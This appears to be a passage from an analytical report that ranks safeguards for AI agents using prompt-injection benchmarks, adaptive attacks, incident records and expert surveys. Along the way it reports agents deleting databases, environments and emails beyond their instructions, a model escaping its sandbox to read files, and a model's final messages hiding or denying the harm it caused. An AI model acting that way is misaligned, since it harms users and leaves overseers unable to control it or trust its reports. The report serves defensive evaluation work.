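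Published defences also do worse when researchers design attacks for them. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which such attacks succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences. Du and colleagues tested RATION this way in the telecoms tasks. The benchmark's ordinary attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, and two automated methods that adapted to RATION raised this to 12.0% and 15.7%. After the researchers added a check for the main weakness they had found, both rates fell to 1.2%, which is encouraging, though future attackers will look for other weaknesses.

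#### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if attackers can easily try again. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

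1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because attempts almost always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others. A company should therefore use a rate measured at the number of attempts it expects, instead of extrapolating from the rate for a single attempt.

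Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the public competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark, participants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) therefore separates attempts from submissions. The success rate per submission would usually be higher than the rate per attempt, since people tend to submit the attacks that seem to have worked.

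CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once, including one that Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The models are not equally risky, however, because the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testing a robust model with attacks found on a weaker one is therefore likely to make the robust model look safer than it is.

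### From a test score to expected harm

To use a test result in a harm ranking, a company has to add two numbers that the test can't supply:

Expected harm = attacks that reach the agent each year × attack success rate × loss per success

Suppose that 200 planted instructions reach a company's coding agent each year and each success costs $5,000. (Both figures are assumptions.) If the agent runs on Opus 5, the Shade results give:

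| Attacker | Harm without probes | Harm with probes | Harm removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier | $26,800 | $3,900 | $22,900 |
| Stronger | $909,300 | $182,100 | $727,200 |

If a filter like this cost $50,000 a year, its harm score would be about 0.46 against the earlier attacker and 14.5 against the stronger one. The company doesn't need to know exactly how skilled its attackers are, however. If a share q of the attempts come from the stronger attacker and the rest from the earlier one, the filter pays for itself when:

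$22,900 + q × $704,300 > $50,000

This is true when q is above about 4%. So the company only has to judge whether at least one attempt in 25 will be as good as the stronger attacker's, which is easier than estimating the average success rate.

The cost of lost work can also change the ranking. With the same 200 attacks and $5,000 loss, the DTap results imply $165,000 of remaining harm with RATION and $112,000 with Tool Filter. Tool Filter removes $53,000 more harm, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks is 51.4 percentage points lower than with RATION. If the company has 10,000 tasks a year and both safeguards cost the same to run, Tool Filter is better only when a completed task is worth less than about $10.

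The number of attacks is the weakest part of the calculation because researchers choose the attacks in a test. A test can show what happens when an agent encounters a good attack, but not how often that occurs in real use. Gray Swan picked its 1,804 attacks partly because they worked on several models, and Anthropic picked browser scenarios in which the agent always encounters the planted text. Many real attacks will be cruder, or the agent will never read them.

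### Preventing attacks and limiting damage

An attack success rate counts all successes equally, although some are much more harmful than others. CAISI's five attack tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program. Success rates varied widely between the tasks, and CAISI warns that a rare data theft may deserve more attention than a common but harmless email.

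The average attack success rate can be misleading. In a hypothetical test, half the attacks try to send a harmless email and half try to steal data. The emails succeed in 90% of attempts and cost nothing, while the thefts succeed in 10% and cost $100,000 each. The average success rate is 50%. A filter that stops all of the emails and none of the thefts lowers the average to 5% without preventing any harm.

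A safeguard that limits damage can reduce expected harm by the same proportion whoever the attacker is. If the company in the earlier calculation caps its loss at $500 per successful attack instead of $5,000, it removes 90% of the expected harm, which is $24,120 against the earlier attacker and $818,370 against the stronger one. In each case, that is more than the probes remove. The cap also makes the $50,000 filter less valuable, because the filter then pays for itself only if about 68% of attempts come from the stronger attacker, instead of 4%.

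Caps are more complicated in practice. If an attacker can repeat a $500 payment, the total also needs a limit, and a payment limit does nothing to protect files from theft. The equivalent for data is to give the agent access only to the records it needs. But damage limits have a clear advantage when attackers can keep trying. With the probes on, Shade's stronger version still broke all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 at least once in 200 attempts.

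Research has concentrated on prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and identified 452 safeguards. It classed 54.6% as preventing attacks, 31.2% as detecting them, 10.6% as containing the damage, 3.1% as repairing what an attack has corrupted, and only 0.4%, or two safeguards, as supporting recovery. Two readers who classified safeguards independently agreed on the type only 69% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but their disagreement can't explain such a large imbalance. The review also selected sources about attacks, which may cover backups less than a general security manual would.

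### Mistakes and misuse

Few of these tests cover agents that cause harm without an attacker. Du and colleagues include a small test in which a website returns an ordinary error and the agent may respond by searching places the user never authorised. When a requested page was missing, an agent with no defence acted unsafely in 83.3% of runs. The best existing defence lowered this to 25.0%, and RATION lowered it to zero. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 12 runs. If the sample was that small, RATION's true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

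The result is still useful because some defences that worked well against planted text did little in this test. AttriGuard allowed 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo but 75% of the unsafe responses to a missing page. A company whose agents mostly read internal files should give more weight to tests like this one than to the much larger literature on injection.

Misuse by the agent's own user needs a separate test. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests, 10 times each, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It also completed 98.4% of runs on 61 permitted but sensitive requests, so it was not refusing all security-related requests. It refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5.

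An AI agent that resists one kind of harm may not resist another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A company worried about misuse by its own staff could therefore make itself less safe by choosing a model based on injection scores alone.

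### Safeguards in combination

Most tests compare one safeguard with none, while real agents usually have several. Anthropic's browser test includes a combination, but its before-and-after figures for auto mode don't separate the effect of the probes from that of the action check, so a company that already has the probes can't tell how much the action check would add. Du and colleagues' step-by-step test of RATION is more informative because it shows how much each control adds to the previous ones.

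Combining safeguards can also make an agent less safe. Anthropic has a separate safeguard against misuse that sometimes passes a request from Fable 5.1 to an older model. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, all of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The misuse safeguard seems to have increased the risk from these attacks, although the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways. Anthropic says it is working on this interaction.

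Together with NRT-Bench, where the same guardrails helped one model and harmed another, this is a good reason to test the complete system instead of only multiplying the separate effects.

### How quickly results age

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, coding looked weaker. Shade's stronger version broke nearly every coding scenario, while Fable 5.1 failed in only 2 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. These tests used different attackers, so they can't show exactly how much each model improved, but a company that had relied on the February results would have wrongly protected its computer-use agent before its coding agent.

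A model's score can also get worse when nothing about the model changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September report gives a figure of 4.8% for the same model. By then the benchmark covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had begun counting requests that another model answered.

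New models aren't always improvements either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. Fable 5.1 then did better than Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, so the September results are already for an older model.

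Attackers also get regular practice. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. A company should rerun its own tests whenever it changes the model, and include recent attacks in them. Safeguards outside the model, such as payment limits, should need less retesting because they depend less on how the model interprets text.

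### Tested order and citation order

Citation counts and agent tests mostly cover different safeguards, so there is no good way to calculate a correlation between the two rankings. The table below compares some entries from Saeri and colleagues' scan of 13 documents with the closest tests. Attack success rates are from DTap.

| Safeguard | Documents (out of 13) | Closest controlled test on agents |
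|---|---:|---|
| Risk management | 13 | Apparently none |
| Testing and auditing | 12 | Apparently none of whether testing reduces harm |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 9 | Automated action check: 38.7% to 26.6% |
| Incident response and recovery | 9 | Apparently none |
| Staged deployment | 5 | Apparently none |
| Narrow agent permissions | No separate category | Three systems: 38.7% to between 31.1% and 11.2% |

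The scan has no separate category for the best-tested safeguard in the table, and there is no test of the most-cited one. Newer agent guidance also recommends human oversight and sandboxing, but there don't seem to be controlled tests of how many harmful actions real reviewers catch or how much harm a sandbox prevents. Sandboxes can also fail. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness to read files outside its sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

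Even specific technical recommendations are often untested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them. The reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32 of the tested cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Direct tests therefore showed strong protection in about 5% of the 660 cases.

An untested safeguard shouldn't get a harm-reduction score of zero. Risk management, for example, may lead a company to choose better permissions, and a benchmark that lasts a few minutes can't measure that. Recovery would be much easier to test. Researchers could let an agent delete a simulated database, then compare the time and data lost with and without separate backups. To test human approval, they could give reviewers a realistic queue with a few planted attacks and vary the number of requests per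 hour. Both experiments would produce figures that a company could use directly in a ranking by harm reduction.

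## Incident records and expert surveys

Most reported incidents in which an agent did real damage involved no attacker, unlike most controlled tests on agents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each report with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, then kept 199 confirmed incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm.

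The 199 incidents include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents harmed people or companies. Of these, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Published attacks are therefore not representative of the incidents that have caused harm so far.

### Which safeguards were missing

The most common cause of actual harm, in 23 of the 72 incidents, was an agent acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, recipient or amount. In 21 more, the agent took a high-impact action that an ordinary business process would have limited or sent to somebody for confirmation. Language models assigned these causes. A different model relabelled all 72 incidents without seeing the first labels. In 66 cases it agreed about whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 did it agree about the cause. The split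 between accidents and attacks is therefore more reliable than the list of causes.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what users could do when something went wrong, using a larger collection of 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Of these, 453 involved systems with little autonomy, including many chatbots, so the table below uses only the 242 in which the system took the lead. An incident can appear in more than one row. The last column, added for this report, gives a judgment of which common safeguard is the closest match.

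| Failure | Incidents (of 242) | Closest safeguard |
|---|---:|---|
| Agent went beyond the request | 91 (38%) | Narrow permissions |
| No time to stop a visible failure | 54 (22%) | Approval before the action |
| Error went unnoticed | 38 (16%) | Monitoring and testing |
| User could not easily pause or limit the agent | 36 (15%) | Enforced limits |
| Old permissions carried over into new work | 28 (12%) | Permissions that expire |
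| No effective way to repair the damage | 20 (8%) | Rollback and backups |
| Attempt to stop the agent failed | 17 (7%) | A stop control outside the agent |

Some of the organisations nominally had the right safeguard. Amazon required two people to approve production changes, but its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule. The agent decided to delete and recreate an environment, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Better reviewers would not have helped, because the agent could skip review.

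Instructions to the agent are an even weaker safeguard. A user of the personal agent OpenClaw had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, and deleted more than 200 emails. The user, who works on AI alignment at Meta, repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to get to her computer to end the process.

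### Replaying the incidents

An incident report can suggest that a safeguard was missing, but it can't show that the safeguard would have prevented the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this by rebuilding 96 incidents offline. Every simulation had a version with the hazard identified in the report, and almost all also had a version without it. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. In the simulation, an agent that runs the software's tests wipes the live records if the hazard is present, but only a temporary database if it isn't.

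In simulations, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. This is strong evidence that the hazards blamed for such accidents can cause them, although the accident rates may differ in real products.

The researchers also ran about half of the simulations with safeguards. With checks on the agent's tools, such as restricted credentials and spending caps, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%). When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around these checks, harm rose to 98 of 352 sessions (28%). None of the models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions, but this user approved only what the task required, so the result shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve. Confirmation also seems to have made tasks harder to finish. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions with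 confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without safeguards.

When a warning after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, but the other four models still did so in up to 62%. Repeating the user's rule left the harm rate at 67% to 80%. However, someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning, and a company that knows its tests can wipe a live database should run them on a different one.

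### What the records leave out

Most incident records do not mention how safeguards performed. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found no public information on this for 390 of the 487 records they compiled in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers 2022 to 2026. News outlets also rarely report on safeguards that work. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate how effective any safeguard is, even though their employer sells security products for agents.

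Their data show how easily such an estimate could go wrong. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, actual harm occurred in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents and 8% of those on agents that needed approval. This difference doesn't show that approval prevents most harm, because 23 of the 25 records on agents with approval came from researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which almost never involve a victim. After the researchers gave each group in the full registry the same mix of record types, the shares were 45% and 41%. Even the adjusted figures are unreliable, because only two of the 25 records describe events outside research.

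A count of missing safeguards has a similar problem. As with endpoint security among Akira's victims, the share of affected companies that lacked a safeguard means little without the share among other companies. Even that comparison can mislead, because a safeguard can affect which accidents get reported. A company that restores its data in ten minutes has little reason to tell anyone, so its accident may never be recorded.

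Under-reporting probably also makes attacks look rarer than they are. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, while a company may never notice that an agent has leaked its customer list. Among the 72 incidents that caused actual harm, accidents outnumber attacks by 62 to 10. If accidents were 6.2 times as likely to be reported as attacks, the true numbers would be equal. For prompt injection alone, accidents would have to be 31 times as likely to be reported. That ratio is large enough to suggest that accidents have been more common than successful injections, but it is weak evidence about future attacks or about which kind of incident does more harm.

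Catalogues also miss incidents that are already public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in their study. At that rate, they missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two databases. None of the 23 needed a new category, so their list of failure types is probably more complete than their incident counts.

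Better records would help more than a larger number of similar ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend recording how autonomous the agent was, whether it had to stop for approval, and whether anyone could undo the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing a chain of causes back to the organisation's own practices. Investigators shouldn't rely on the agent's account for any of this, because in the simulations Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

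### What organisations did afterwards

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines responses to AI incidents of all kinds. The researchers used the model GPT-5-mini to extract actions taken in response to incidents from 9,705 news articles in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's incident monitor, and found actions in 6,893 of them. The model then drafted categories for these actions, and the researchers compared its drafts with the 23 subcategories from the MIT scan of frameworks.

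Many responses did not fit. The researchers added nine subcategories, seven of them in four new categories:

- Corrective and restrictive actions, such as removing a feature or suspending a product
- Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and government investigations
- Financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or a ban on sales
- Avoidance and denial, such as refusing to accept responsibility

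The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. The paper's headline figure of 67% compares the new labels with the old ones. This 40% share suggests that the frameworks leave out a lot of what happens after an incident, though some of it, such as a lawsuit against the company, is not a safeguard the company could adopt. The most useful addition is probably the option to restrict or switch off a system. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after a dispute that cost it $482 in refunds. A company could plan for this in advance, but a coverage ranking based on the 13 documents would not list it separately.

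Despite its title, the study shows which responses organisations used but not whether they worked. Popchanovska and colleagues did not follow the incidents to see whether the problem came back, or compare organisations that responded in different ways. One of their examples lists YouTube's actions over disturbing videos in its children's app, including an apology and the removal of more than 50 channels, but according to the headline of the source article, the app was still showing such videos. The researchers also count denial as a mitigation, although they acknowledge that it limits liability rather than harm.

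The counts are also hard to interpret as popularity because they cover articles, so one famous incident can contribute many labels. Journalists are also more likely to report an apology or a product withdrawal than a change to access permissions. The researchers reviewed 300 classified texts by hand and found that different prompts changed the share of each category by only 1% to 3%. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they aren't evidence of effectiveness.

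### What experts rate as effective

With so little outcome data, the alternative is to ask people who study the risks. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures, and 76 completed the survey. About 41% of respondents worked in academia, 39% in non-profits and only 8% in industry. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues had surveyed experts on safety practices for artificial general intelligence, but did not ask about specific risks or collect the experts' reasons.

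Uuk and colleagues asked respondents how much they agreed that each measure "would effectively reduce" four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Respondents had to assume the measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator". They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

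Incident reporting and sharing of security information had the widest agreement, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Several experts compared it to reporting in aviation and wanted it to include near misses, which would fill one of the main gaps in today's incident records. Risk assessments before deployment followed at 70% to 86%, then third-party audits at 62% to 87%. Almost two-thirds of respondents put audits in their top ten. With 76 respondents, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points even if the sample is representative, so the order of these three is uncertain.

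The ratings of some measures depended heavily on the risk. Agreement ranged from 51% to 84% for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but only from 66% to 75% for whistleblower protections. The experts' comments explain some of this variation. Several thought that pre-deployment assessments work better for concrete threats, such as attacks on infrastructure, than for gradual effects on democracy. Others thought the same of emergency drills. An average rating across all four risks would hide these differences, as a citation count does.

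*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a newer expert ranking that covers risks instead of measures. It reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations continued as usual. With what the survey called pragmatic mitigations, only five risks remained above 10%. The experts therefore expect safeguards to help, but the result covers the whole package and doesn't show which ones to choose. It also doesn't show how much each risk fell, since a drop from 11% to 9% would be enough to move a risk below the threshold.

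### Ratings compared with citations

Uuk and colleagues list the publications behind each of their measures, so readers can compare ratings with citations. The table shows their eight priority measures, ordered by the midpoint of the agreement range. The last column gives document counts from the MIT scan where the categories match closely.

| Measure | Agreement, by risk | Sources listed | MIT scan (of 13) |
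|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% | 7 | 11 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 7 | – |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% | 4 | 12 |
| External review of a developer's testing | 63–83% | 1 | – |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 2 | – |
| Risk-focused governance | 59–79% | 8 | – |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% | 2 | – |
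| Risk thresholds that halt development | 51–78% | 4 | 11 |

The two rankings are similar for incident reporting and risk assessments, which have many sources and high ratings. They differ most for governance structures, which have the most sources but rank sixth by rating, and for external reviews of testing, which have a single source but rank fourth by rating. Across the eight measures, the rank correlation between number of sources and rating is about 0.27. With so few measures, all of them near the top of the ratings, this correlation can't be distinguished from zero.

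The MIT counts separate the measures even less, because incident reporting, risk thresholds and information security are tied. Experts put incident reporting at the top of the table and risk thresholds at the bottom, while information security had mixed ratings and missed the top eight. That result isn't a reason for companies to neglect security, because the survey was about harm to society from large AI models, and a company whose agent handles customer data faces different risks.

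*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also finds a mismatch when it compares 684 federal documents on AI with the Delphi study's vulnerability ratings for each sector. Experts rated finance and healthcare as highly vulnerable, but the documents covered them less than public administration and national security. The documents also rarely discussed risks from interactions between agents. However, Hung and colleagues left out most general laws, and banks and hospitals already have many rules that don't mention AI. A sector with a low count can therefore still be protected by rules that the study didn't include.

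### Why ratings are not an independent check

Expert ratings are not an independent test of the frameworks, because many of the same people contribute to both. Anthony Barrett, who answered the Uuk survey, is the lead author of a risk-management profile that the survey lists as a source for ten of its measures. Ben Bucknall, another respondent, co-wrote a source for the measure on researchers' access to models. At least eight of the survey's named respondents co-wrote the Delphi study, as did Ian Eisenberg, the lead author of Credo AI's framework in the MIT scan. Many of the Delphi study's co-authors also served on its panel.

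The choice of measures adds to the overlap. Uuk and colleagues looked for measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks, and cite the 2023 Schuett survey as a source for 15 of the 27. An unpublished measure probably wouldn't have made the list, so experts couldn't have rated it. Agreement between ratings and frameworks may therefore partly be the same opinion counted twice. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that respondents weren't just repeating what the frameworks recommend.

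Wide agreement also doesn't mean a large effect. An expert who expects a measure to reduce a risk by 10% and one who expects 80% could both "strongly agree" that it is effective. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully consider costs, and that assuming good execution may have made some measures look better than they would be in practice. Several respondents made the same objection.

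These omissions can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a perfect audit would remove $300,000 of expected harm and a perfect filter would remove $200,000, so experts who assume good execution might prefer the audit. Suppose that the audit costs $100,000 and a typical auditor achieves 30% of its potential, while the filter costs $60,000 and achieves 90%. The harm scores are then:

Audit: 0.30 × $300,000 / $100,000 = 0.9  
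Filter: 0.90 × $200,000 / $60,000 = 3.0

The filter is well worth buying, and the audit costs more than it saves.
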